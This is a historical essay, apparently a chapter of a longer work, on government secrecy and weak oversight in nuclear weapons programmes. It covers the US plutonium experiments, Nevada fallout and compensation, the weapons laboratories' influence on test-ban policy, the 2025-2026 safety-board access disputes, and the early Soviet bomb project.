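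In the 1940s and 1950s, American doctors commonly used patients in research without telling them, and the Commission was not unusual in this. But it had known better since its first year, when its general manager, Carroll Wilson, set out two requirements in letters of April and November 1947: an experiment must have some prospect of helping the patient, and the patient must agree to it. The second letter called for "informed consent in writing". The seventeen plutonium injections given before the letters met neither requirement. The Commission then used the same requirements to decide which old reports it could release, which gave it a reason to withhold reports of what doctors had done to earlier patients.

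Under the classification guidelines of the time, officials were to protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security, according to the introduction to the secrecy chapter of the *ACHRE Report*, the committee's full report. Until at least April 1949, the Commission's public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before their release. In 1948 the insurance branch worried that one paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. The advisory committee accepts that some officials may have thought bad publicity threatened national security because it could turn voters against the weapons programme. They may have been sincere, but that reasoning would justify hiding almost any mistake.

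After about 1950 the government rarely classified experiments on people, and researchers published many of them in medical journals. But some deception continued. The advisory committee found that the Commission had denied sponsoring any human experiments, although one of its divisions advertised their success. Researchers also used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn babies for secret work on how much fallout was entering human bodies.

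The main report on the plutonium injections, written in 1950, stayed closed to the public until 1971, about 26 years after the first injection. Even then, people had to know enough to ask for it. Congressman Edward Markey publicized the experiments in a House subcommittee report, *Markey Releases Report on Three Decades of Radiation Experiments on U.S. Citizens* (1986), with little effect. The government did not face a national scandal until late 1993, when the Albuquerque Tribune identified several of the plutonium patients and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary began opening the files. By then, 48 years after the first injection, nearly all the patients were dead.

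The government had also deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times, usually to test weapons or equipment or to see how the material spread. In late 1993 congressional auditors could list only thirteen of these releases. The committee thought direct harm to the public was unlikely from the releases for which later researchers had reconstructed the doses. It suggested that the worst result of the releases and the experiments might be lasting distrust.

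The uranium miners suffered far more. At least several hundred died of lung cancer from breathing radon, a radioactive gas, in the underground mines that supplied the weapons programme. Government researchers studied the miners while they worked, and the radon was well above levels known to be dangerous. Officials neither required the mines to install ventilation nor adequately warned the men. Because the hazard was not a military secret, declassifying documents would not have saved the miners, who needed an official with both the power and a reason to require ventilation.

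### Fallout from the Nevada tests

In January 1951 the Commission posted handbills around its new test range in Nevada. According to The Mojave Project's *Downwind Upshot-Knothole*, the handbills stated that health and safety authorities expected no danger outside the range, and that the Commission would not announce in advance when it would explode a bomb.

The tests of spring 1953 dropped heavy fallout on ranches and small towns to the east. Harold Knapp, a scientist who had studied fallout for the Commission, reported that of 11,710 sheep grazing in the area, 1,420 pregnant ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs died that spring and summer (Cibola Citizen, *Requiem for RECA*). The Commission announced that it was "evident" that radioactivity had not killed them, according to a later House report quoted by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2024).

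Ranchers sued and lost in 1956. Knapp told a House subcommittee in 1979 that fallout had been the main cause of the sheep deaths, although a National Research Council report had concluded otherwise. In August 1980, 27 years after the deaths, the subcommittee challenged the official explanation in a damning report, "The Forgotten Guinea Pigs". In 1982 the judge who had heard the ranchers' case ruled that the government had deceived him, but an appeals court overturned that ruling, and the ranchers never won.

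The Commission's own booklets are good evidence of what it knew. *Atomic Test Effects*, which it gave in 1955 to people living near the range, said that their exposure would be low, but conceded that effects beyond the boundary would always be possible and referred to "the exposure you may be asked to accept". It promised that no new test would be larger than those of spring 1953, that low towers would hold only smaller bombs, and that the Commission would be stricter about the weather. The Commission would have had little reason to take these precautions if it had been satisfied with the 1953 tests.

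Another official text from the period, *Warning Procedures*, states that many thousands of measurements had "confirmed" that Nevada fallout caused no illness. The highest reading in an inhabited place came from a motor court near Bunkerville, Nevada, where about fifteen people might have received 7 to 8 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) if they had stayed indefinitely. That was roughly twice the limit the testers used as a guide for the public. The claim about illness also went beyond the evidence, because cancers can take decades to appear and nobody could have ruled them out within a few years. Readings of radiation in the air and on the ground also did not account for the radioactive iodine that children took in by drinking milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass. The iodine collected in the children's thyroid glands.

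A strongly worded article in Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, goes further. It says that Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, knew that people downwind faced serious hazards while he and his associates worked to reassure them. The booklets support the more modest charge that the Commission knew enough to change how it tested bombs but did not tell people living nearby why.

In the early 1980s, Congress ordered a study of radioactive iodine from the tests. The National Cancer Institute published it in 1997, 44 years after people drank the contaminated milk in 1953. According to a summary by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a congressional investigation found that the institute's researchers had substantially delayed the report, even though their data showed that many children across the country had received much higher doses than anyone had believed. Estimates based on the study put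 the number of extra thyroid cancers between about 11,000 and 212,000. The range is wide because scientists calculated it from doses and could not tell which individual cancers fallout had caused.

That uncertainty made lawsuits hard to win. In 1984 a federal judge in Utah found the government liable in ten of 24 test cases, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1987 because the law protects the government from lawsuits over policy choices. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. Silversmith quotes the Justice Department's explanation that claimants do not have to prove causation, only that they lived in a listed area at the relevant time and later developed a listed disease. A payment is therefore an admission that the government put people at risk, but not proof that fallout caused a particular person's illness.

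Under the rules in force before July 2025, the government approved 27,310 claims from people who had lived downwind, paying them about $1.37 billion, and rejected 5,310, according to the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date* (2026). The programme stopped taking claims in June 2024 because Congress had not renewed it, and a budget law revived it in July 2025 with wider eligibility and larger payments. By late February 2026, officials had approved another 742 downwind claims at $100,000 each, and 3,979 were waiting. Claims close again at the end of 2027. Stone (2025) objects that each expiry date leaves survivors unsure whether Congress will renew the law. Members of Congress were still arguing over whom to include more than seventy years after the first Nevada tests, and a 2026 bill would cover communities that the law leaves out (Office of Rep. Moylan, 2026).

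### Promoting and regulating the same industry

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to build and run nuclear reactors under licence. The Commission's five members had to help this new industry grow and also decide whether its reactors were safe, so a strict safety ruling could damage the industry they were trying to build. The Joint Committee, which oversaw the Commission, usually wanted more reactors too.

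John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, where the Commission had set up a biomedical division under Gofman to study the effects of radiation. On 18 November 1969 they told a Senate subcommittee on pollution, chaired by Edmund Muskie of Maine, that the official limit on the public's exposure was far too high. Gofman and Tamplin (1969), in *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, a supplement to that testimony, attacked one of the main foundations of the limit. They wanted to cut it at least tenfold, from an average of 0.17 rads a year to 0.017 or less. (A rad measures how much radiation the body absorbs.)

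Gofman and Tamplin argued that any dose of radiation causes some cancers in proportion to its size, so a slight risk to each person would add up to many deaths across a population of 200 million. Nobody could observe this directly at low doses, because the extra cancers would be too hard to detect among all the others. The Commission rejected their case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970), which included part of a speech by the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who had also signed the Franck Report. Defenders of the limit pointed out that reactors released much less than it allowed, so the predicted deaths would not happen. But if reactors could so easily stay below the limit, they could meet a lower one with little difficulty.

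Scientists outside the Commission were divided. A May 1970 editorial in Physics Today cited Gofman and Tamplin as examples of scientists who had been "less than fully responsible" in public. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote a letter complaining about the editorial. He set out the two men's argument that cautious safety standards should assume small doses do proportional harm until there is good evidence otherwise, and he urged readers to judge the testimony for themselves. The government's own health officials took the testimony seriously. In early 1970 Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld asked for a new review of the limits, enclosing a letter to Muskie that conceded Gofman and Tamplin had used much the same approach as the official expert groups.

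The dispute led the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee on low-level radiation, according to Calabrese, a toxicologist and critic of the theory that risk is proportional to dose. In 1972 the committee estimated fewer deaths than Gofman and Tamplin had, but agreed that the official limit was unnecessarily high. By then the Commission had proposed much tighter limits on what power reactors could release.

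Gofman and Tamplin said that Livermore had retaliated against them. The Joint Committee asked the Commission to investigate, and the Commission sent two of its own officials. They found no evidence of reprisals, according to the September 1970 minutes of the Commission's Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine. Muskie rejected their report as biased and asked the American Association for the Advancement of Science to investigate instead. The Commission did have another reason to review the Livermore division, which helped to study peaceful nuclear explosions, because funding for them was shrinking. This makes it hard to prove why any particular project lost support. But the Commission was investigating whether its own laboratory had punished the Commission's critics, so outsiders had little reason to trust its findings. Both men eventually had to leave Livermore.

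They had more effect than Oppenheimer even though they too lost their positions. They argued from published medical studies, so the Commission could not end the debate by taking away their access to secrets, and scientists like Dyson could check their reasoning. They could also go to a senator who was not on the Joint Committee and had no stake in the nuclear industry.

### How the Commission and the Joint Committee ended

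The National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970, required every federal agency to publish a detailed statement on the environmental effects of its major decisions and to carry out the law "to the fullest extent possible". The Commission tried to do much less. According to the official history published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the commissioners mainly feared delay. In April 1970 the staff was reviewing 49 applications to build or operate nuclear facilities, and the average review for a building permit had grown from about ten months in 1967 to eighteen. The commissioners also thought that nuclear power was cleaner than burning coal, and that paperwork about pollution would distract their engineers from preventing accidents. These concerns were reasonable, but they also suited an agency that wanted reactors built.

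The Commission's lawyers warned in February that a court would probably make it consider environmental effects when it granted licences, and in October that a court would probably find its draft rules too weak. The commissioners adopted only some changes. Under the rules they published in December 1970, the Commission would rely on other agencies' environmental standards without judging whether these were good enough, leave water pollution out of licensing hearings, and let work continue on plants already under construction.

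Environmental groups sued over a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had to weigh the environmental costs and benefits itself in every licensing decision. The court wrote that the Commission's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made a mockery of it. The court could rule this way because the law applied to all agencies and the evidence about rivers and cooling water was public. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg as chairman that summer, did not appeal, and told the industry that it could no longer expect the Commission to fight its political battles.

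By then newspapers were attacking the Commission as well. The New York Times had demanded in an editorial that someone hold it accountable for the effects of its decisions before scores of new plants were built. Other congressional committees had found that they could hold hearings on pollution and public health without the Joint Committee's permission. The oil crisis of 1973 then gave the White House its own reason to reorganise, because it wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy. On 11 October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the Commission. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and nuclear weapons. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

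The breakup of the Commission gave nuclear power stations a regulator separate from the agency that promoted them. But the agency that made nuclear weapons still judged the safety of its own weapons plants, and outside inspectors arrived only later.

The Joint Committee lasted two years longer. In January 1977 the House gave the committee's legislative powers to several other committees, and Congress abolished it later that year. This ended a three-decade alliance between the overseers and the programme, but it also broke up a staff that understood nuclear technology. Responsibility for weapons went to the armed services committees, which, as Symington had found, knew far less about the arsenal.

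### The Progressive case

The government kept its power over Restricted Data when the Commission was broken up. In early 1979 The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that Morland, who had no security clearance, had combined public facts with his own deductions into a description that was Restricted Data from the moment he wrote it. It did not argue that he had seen or stolen classified documents.

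The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes the case in detail. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, partly because Congress had passed no law allowing courts to block publication. This time the Atomic Energy Act let the government ask a court to block disclosures in advance, and Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March 1979. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster, and he found ideas in it that he could not find in public sources.

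The magazine's editors wanted to show that the government's secrecy did not work and gave Americans a false sense of safety. Warren replied that citizens could debate nuclear weapons without the technical details. He also contrasted the article with the Pentagon Papers, which he thought more likely to embarrass the government than to endanger the country. His distinction is useful because the hydrogen bomb's design was the kind of secret that Restricted Data existed to protect, while the plutonium reports were not. The basic design dated from 1951, so the government had kept it officially secret for 28 years, and the Commission had kept the plutonium reports from the public for almost as long.

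The lawsuit helped reveal the secret. By going to court, the government confirmed that Morland was broadly right, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown stated in a public affidavit that the article correctly described the bomb's basic principles. Secrecy had also revealed what it was meant to hide in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped its case, so no higher court decided whether it could classify a private citizen's ideas.

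People who want to know how a bomb works can study physics and look for clues, and foreign governments can pay thousands of scientists to do it. The plutonium patients could not investigate in this way because they did not know there was anything to look for.

The Department of Energy told Congress in 1980 that the law had worked, since a court had enforced it. Representative Paul McCloskey replied that the law had not suppressed the information and that nobody had violated it. He asked Eric Fygi, a department lawyer, whether the threat of the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. "That may very well be true," Fygi answered. The threat of prosecution also hampered the House subcommittee investigating the case, because department witnesses declined to discuss it while prosecutors were still considering charges. Warren's order also still restricted key documents. For both reasons,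 the committee published its report that December without reaching a judgement on the case.

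## 1958–2026: The weapons laboratories' influence on policy, and the inspectors added later

When Congress broke up the Commission, it left the weapons laboratories in place. Los Alamos and Livermore went on designing nuclear explosives, and Sandia, in New Mexico, engineered the other parts of the weapons. The Department of Energy has owned all three since 1977 and now also uses them for AI research.

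### Who the scientists work for

The department sets the tasks at these contractor-run laboratories but does not employ the scientists. The University of California employed those at Los Alamos and Livermore, under a contract that came up for renewal every five years, according to the university's Academic Senate, its faculty body. Companies in which the university is a partner have run Los Alamos since 2006 and Livermore since 2007.

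Weapons scientists valued the academic freedom that came with a university employer, though how much they had was debatable. Clemmitt's *U. Of California Debates Its Role In Managing Federal Weapons Labs* describes a dispute before one contract renewal over whether the university encouraged free inquiry at the laboratories or compromised its own.

The federal nuclear weapons agency has about 1,800 staff of its own to oversee contractors with more than 55,000 employees, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Judging a weapon's design takes years of experience with classified work, which few officials have. Secrecy rules also keep most outside physicists from seeing the data, so a president usually has to ask a bomb's designers whether it will work.

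The government founded Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, so it has a second source of advice. But the rivalry also gave each laboratory a reason to ask for more tests. In July 1958 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, privately thought nine tests in Nevada the following year would be too many for his laboratory. He expected Livermore to want more than nine, and asked senior colleagues whether Los Alamos had to keep up.

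### The laboratories and the test ban

The laboratories used nuclear tests to check new designs, so a ban threatened much of their work. In June 1957 Edward Teller and two colleagues told President Eisenhower that a few more years of testing could produce bombs with almost no fallout. Eisenhower suspended American tests anyway in October 1958. The Soviet Union soon stopped too, and the pause lasted until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961.

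In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. *Government Officials Since Eisenhower Have Seen Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban as Vital* (Burr, 2010) attributes that exception to a dispute with Moscow over how to verify a complete ban. Among laboratory leaders, Bradbury supported the treaty before the Senate, while Teller and John Foster, Livermore's director, argued against it. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after the Kennedy administration promised an active programme of underground tests and continued support for the laboratories.

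President Jimmy Carter wanted to end underground tests as well. The heads of the armed services opposed this in March 1977, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). By the spring of 1978, Burr writes, the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories were questioning whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests, and Carter gave up his plan for a permanent treaty in favour of a five-year one. On 15 June Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, met Carter and objected to the five-year treaty too.

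Four scientists with long experience at Los Alamos contradicted the directors. FAS's *Sunset Law on Federal Employees*, an October 1978 newsletter issue that also covered the test ban, reports that the physicist Richard Garwin drafted a letter to Carter in August. Bradbury, by then retired, and J. Carson Mark, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, signed it. The Nobel laureate Hans Bethe later endorsed it. They wrote that inspectors found defects almost entirely by taking weapons apart and testing the non-nuclear components. They added that the government could replace a decayed part with a new one made to the original specifications, which earlier tests had proved.

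Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official responsible for weapons, conceded that no weapon in the stockpile had deteriorated enough to fail. Kerr, who became director of Los Alamos the next year, worried that people under pressure would introduce new designs or poorly reasoned changes, and that nobody would discover the mistake without a test. His concern was sensible, but a rule against altering proven designs would have dealt with much of it, and would also have left the laboratories with less to do.

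Agnew later said that he and Batzel had turned Carter around. The dates only partly support this, because Carter had already retreated to a five-year ban before they met him. The negotiations eventually failed as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, also points to vigorous lobbying and to a shift in the debate from whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating to whether its own weapons would keep working. That shift strengthened the laboratories, because seismologists anywhere could study detection, while most of the evidence on reliability was secret and held by the laboratories.

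In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Congress passed a law that suspended nuclear testing for nine months, allowed a limited number of further tests, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. The United States had already held its last nuclear test, in September 1992. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that he would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, and cited assurances from the laboratory directors that they could maintain the weapons without tests.

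In return, the laboratories received stockpile stewardship, a programme that cost more than $4 billion a year and paid for supercomputers, lasers and other experiments. Their directors would also report every year on whether the weapons remained safe and reliable. Clinton said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials lost confidence in an essential weapon. This gave the laboratories a formal part in deciding whether testing should resume.

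Physics World describes one of the new facilities, the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, as a key component of the work. Officials at Livermore and the department knowingly played down the facility's technical problems, according to a campaign group, Taxpayers for Common Sense, in its summary of a GAO report. The group says the officials won the first funding with a cost estimate that was too low.

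The bargain did not get the treaty ratified. Burr describes the laboratories' support for the treaty as lukewarm at best, and in 1999 the Senate voted 48 to 51, far short of the two-thirds majority needed. But GAO notes that the weapons agency still relies on laboratory research and a skilled workforce instead of nuclear explosions. This long record supports Garwin and his colleagues' position over Kerr's, although the laboratories have had computers and instruments that nobody in 1978 could be sure they would get.

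### The X-ray laser

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence against Soviet missiles, a project that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Livermore hoped to contribute an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The device would send out beams to shoot down missiles in flight an instant before the blast destroyed it. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons design work, was responsible for the research, and Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood promoted it in Washington.

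GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) follows the dispute through their letters and briefings. On 22 December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction to Keyworth, saying that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. Batzel preferred that he not send it, because Keyworth was a physicist who already knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

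A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a far more powerful version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. Livermore had not carried out a nuclear test of the idea. In a draft letter to Nitze, Woodruff called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". He estimated that even the original version would need about $150 million a year for several years to reach its target brightness, and that a complete weapon would then cost several billion dollars more. Batzel again preferred him not to send the letter, this time because it discussed funding outside the normal budget process.

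Batzel did let Woodruff make his case in person. Woodruff met Keyworth briefly in February 1984 and Nitze for about two hours a year later, but left Nitze nothing in writing. He never put his view to McFarlane, and he failed to get a meeting with William Casey, the director of the CIA. Wood had briefed Casey in April 1985 using test results that Livermore later found to be wrong.

Woodruff resigned in October 1985 and filed a grievance with the university in April 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quotes him explaining that staying would have lent his credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. He wrote that Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and barred him from assignments that would give him "visibility". In October 1987 a group of scientists, most of them opposed to Star Wars, released the letter, which an unknown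 person had mailed to one of them. They also released a memo in which a university official suggested making the complaint so bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme *60 Minutes*.

The first people to investigate had close ties to the laboratories. An assistant to the university's president concluded that the two sides had a valid difference of opinion. The Energy Department asked George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to investigate. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken only for themselves. Dacey thought Batzel had been entitled to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing. The officials who had received the claims told Foster that they did not feel misled.

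The congressional auditors did not fully vindicate Woodruff, because Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he criticised. In January 1984 he had described two of the three measurements in Teller's first letter as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Scientists who knew the programme disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate. The claim about the desk-sized device was harder to defend, since Batzel told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported it.

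For its 1988 report, GAO used Livermore's official statements as its standard without judging whether they were correct, so it could not have detected an exaggeration that the whole laboratory shared. It also did not examine Woodruff's grievance. An earlier report, GAO (1986), had described the laser as a research programme with many unresolved issues and noted doubts about some of the test data. When a congressman later asked GAO to retract the 1988 report, it refused, but allowed that some of the scientists might since have changed their minds (The Scientist, *National Lab Briefs*).

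Energy Secretary John Herrington backed Teller. In the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, he said that scientists should argue out such disputes inside the laboratory if airing them would damage it. Woodruff by then led Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties, but he had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable. Livermore never produced an X-ray laser weapon, and the government ended the programme in the early 1990s.

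### Capture or sincere advice

The case that the laboratories captured policy rests on their interest in the outcome and their control of information. They gained money and work from continued testing and new weapons, their directors had access to presidents, and Livermore's director kept a senior scientist's objections out of the written record.

But presidents often rejected the laboratories' advice. Eisenhower suspended testing over Teller's objections and, according to an oral history at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, also turned down some of the weapons Herbert York proposed for Livermore. Kennedy signed a treaty that Livermore's director opposed. When the laboratories did get their way under Carter, the Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress wanted the same thing, so it is hard to say how much the directors affected the outcome. No statute had told the laboratories to pursue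 a test ban, so opposing one did not divert the programme from a purpose set in law. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the test ban record shows influence but does not prove capture.

The directors were probably sincere, too. Teller had believed in bigger and better weapons since the 1940s, before there was a Livermore laboratory to benefit from them. But sincerity is only a partial defence, because a laboratory tends to attract people who believe in its work, and they can mislead a government without lying. The government therefore needs someone who can see the same data and has no stake in the answer. Bradbury could contradict the directors in 1978 partly because he had retired, whereas Woodruff still worked for Batzel and needed his agreement to send a letter.

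### Checks from outside the laboratories

The checks that Congress and the courts added from the late 1980s dealt mainly with safety, pollution and security, and did little to test the laboratories' claims about weapons. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by an Energy Department official, attributes the board's creation to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public.

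The board has five seats for nuclear safety experts. It can investigate, hold hearings and send recommendations to the energy secretary, who must respond but may reject them. It cannot order a plant to change anything. In 2012 it recommended decontaminating a building at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where a fire could expose more than 1,000 workers to radiation thousands of times above the annual limits. Six years later the board was still not satisfied, according to ProPublica's *nuclear safety board slams energy department plan to weaken oversight* (2018).

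Criminal law had more force. On 6 June 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents with a warrant to search for evidence of environmental crimes raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. The plant stopped making cores later that year and never resumed. In 1992 Rockwell, the contractor that had run it, pleaded guilty to ten environmental offences and paid $18.5 million. The raid was possible because general pollution laws applied to weapons plants, as a federal court in Tennessee had confirmed in a 1984 hazardous waste case. But the prosecutors charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury wanted them to, and a judge kept much of the evidence secret.

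In 1992 Congress also extended the nuclear industry's whistleblower law to employees of the Energy Department's contractors. If a contractor punished a worker for raising a nuclear safety concern, the Labor Department could now order it to reinstate the worker and repay lost wages. This might have helped a technician who reported a leak, but it would not clearly have covered Woodruff, who had complained about exaggerated claims for a weapon. Workers can also take safety concerns to the board. In 2025, an investigation prompted by allegations from workers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, identified 19 possible safety improvements.

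The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began work in March 2000, can give the laboratories orders. Congress created it after allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, hoping that a separate agency would manage the weapons complex better. It is part of the Energy Department, but only the energy secretary and deputy secretary can direct its staff from outside the agency. NNSA awards the laboratories' contracts, sets their tasks and controls their funding, so it has far more power over them than the safety board has. It is also responsible for producing the weapons, so it cannot be an independent check on whether the country needs them or whether production is moving too fast.

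### Nuclear oversight in 2026

The board needs three members for a quorum, the minimum for using its full powers. It fell to two in January 2025, when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired, and to one in October, when another member's term expired. In earlier years he might have stayed on, but GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that a law for the 2020 financial year stopped most members from serving past their terms. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) found that the Senate had received no nominations by November 2025.

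Patricia Lee has been the only member since then, with a staff of about 130. Malone reported in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* that the board would lose its power to issue recommendations by January 2026 unless the administration filled more seats. Lee was still the only member in July, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. Both parties share the blame for the vacancies, because the board has not had a full membership since before the COVID-19 pandemic.

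The board also began to lose access to information. In July 2025 it told Congress that the department had denied none of its requests in the previous six months (DNFSB 2025). In January 2026 it reported delays but no formal refusals (DNFSB 2026). It then listed eight explicit denials in the following six months and described its access problems as the most significant in its history (DNFSB 2026).

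Several of the denials stemmed from a memo of 10 March 2026, which DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of protest. In the memo, Sosson and an NNSA official told field managers not to give the board draft safety rules or internal deliberations, and to refer doubtful requests to headquarters. They argued that the board could review only standards already in force, and that the law excluded the safety of the weapons from its work.

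The department is right that the board only advises, and its officials may discuss drafts more frankly if outsiders cannot read them. But the Atomic Energy Act entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The clause that excludes weapon safety also gives the board any weapons information it needs for its other duties. The department tried similar limits in 2018, and Congress responded by amending the Act. The amended text forbids the board to publish deliberative information, a rule that would be pointless if the board had no right to see it. Some officials also cited the board's lack of a quorum to justify their silence, but the board replied that the duty to cooperate does not depend on one.

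The dispute has stopped some safety work. The board could not finish reviewing the electrical testers used at Pantex, where stray current entering a nuclear explosive could be very dangerous. It also could not see many of the safety rules the department was rewriting, including drafts on protecting workers from radiation, while NNSA was increasing production. *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, suggests that the department's Project Velocity aims to weaken safety rules and oversight. The department describes its changes more favourably. Edwards (2026), in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*, reports that it revised its laboratory rules that August to "streamline oversight".

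NNSA's own supervision has also shrunk. During the government shutdown that began in October 2025, it sent most of its federal staff home for the first time in recent history. DNFSB (2026) found that some contractors continued significant nuclear work with little day-to-day federal observation. Newhouse (2026), citing GAO, reported a year later that civil service reductions had more than reversed the agency's recent hiring gains and led it to reduce its oversight of the security of nuclear materials.

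The board can report a refusal to Congress, but it cannot force the department to hand anything over. In November 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access at the Nevada site. The items the board had told Congress were withheld included unredacted reports from senior officials and schedules of highly hazardous activities.

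## 1945–1993: Weapons programmes in the Soviet Union, Britain and South Africa

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin signed an order creating a Special Committee to build an atomic bomb. The order, published by the Wilson Center as *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), barred outside organisations and individuals from interfering in the work, or demanding information about it, without permission from the State Defense Committee, which Stalin chaired. American law, by contrast, entitles the nuclear safety board to information, even when officials withhold it.

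### Privilege and fear in the Soviet programme

Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the secret police, chaired the Special Committee and took charge of spying abroad for information about the bomb. Only two of the committee's nine members were scientists, the physicists Igor Kurchatov, who directed the research, and Pyotr Kapitsa. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov, in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*, describe the committee's authority as "practically unlimited". Its weapons laboratory, in the settlement of Sarov, could put up buildings without approved plans or cost estimates. Sarov then disappeared from every map published in the country.

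Stalin wanted the scientists to be comfortable. In an hour-long conversation recorded in Kurchatov's (1946) *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, he said the state could let several thousand people live "better than very well", with country houses and cars. In the same conversation, someone the notes do not identify questioned whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were really working for the motherland. During the war, Beria had suspected that the intelligence about an American bomb was a trick, and The Independent quotes him warning an adviser, "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar."

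Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, puts the programme's workforce in the late 1940s in the hundreds of thousands, many of them prisoners on building sites, and notes that the haste of the work damaged workers' health and the environment.

In the autumn of 1945 Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria, who ran the project, held the conductor's baton but could not read the score. He proposed that administrators' orders should need a scientist's signature, which would have given scientists a veto, and asked to leave the committee if nothing changed. Stalin released him that December. Kapitsa lost his research institute the following August and did not get it back until 1955, after Beria's fall. His letters objected to the project's management, and he may have wanted to run it himself, though people later told the story as a refusal to build the bomb.

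Lev Landau, one of the country's best theoretical physicists, was more cautious. The Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) is a translated KGB report from December 1957 that draws on informers and hidden microphones. According to the report, Landau called himself "an educated slave" and decided in 1952 to do as little weapons work as he could, though he was very careful about how he refused. He said that he would have done only pure science if being Jewish had not made him vulnerable. By 1955, two years after Stalin's death, he felt safe enough to tell the minister that he would not return to secret projects. Informers may have got his words wrong, but the report shows that the police were listening to him at home.

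The physicists had some collective power because Stalin needed them. In 1952 a naval newspaper attacked Einstein's theories as reactionary, and similar campaigns had already wrecked Soviet genetics. Eleven physicists wrote to Beria that nuclear research could not do without relativity, and the expected purge never came. The Independent's *Obituary* of the bomb designer Yuli Khariton repeats Landau's remark that the survival of Soviet physics was the first success of nuclear deterrence. The scientists had won by arguing that the state would get better weapons if it left physics alone, which was no use to anyone who wanted fewer weapons.

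### Sakharov's objections

Andrei Sakharov, the youngest of the eleven, joined the hydrogen bomb project in 1948. He recalled that nobody had asked for his consent. His design produced the bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1953, and at 32 he became the youngest full member of the Academy of Sciences. sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a biography that relies heavily on his memoirs, describes his large salary and his half of a cottage at Sarov, where lines of prisoners with guard dogs passed his windows every morning.

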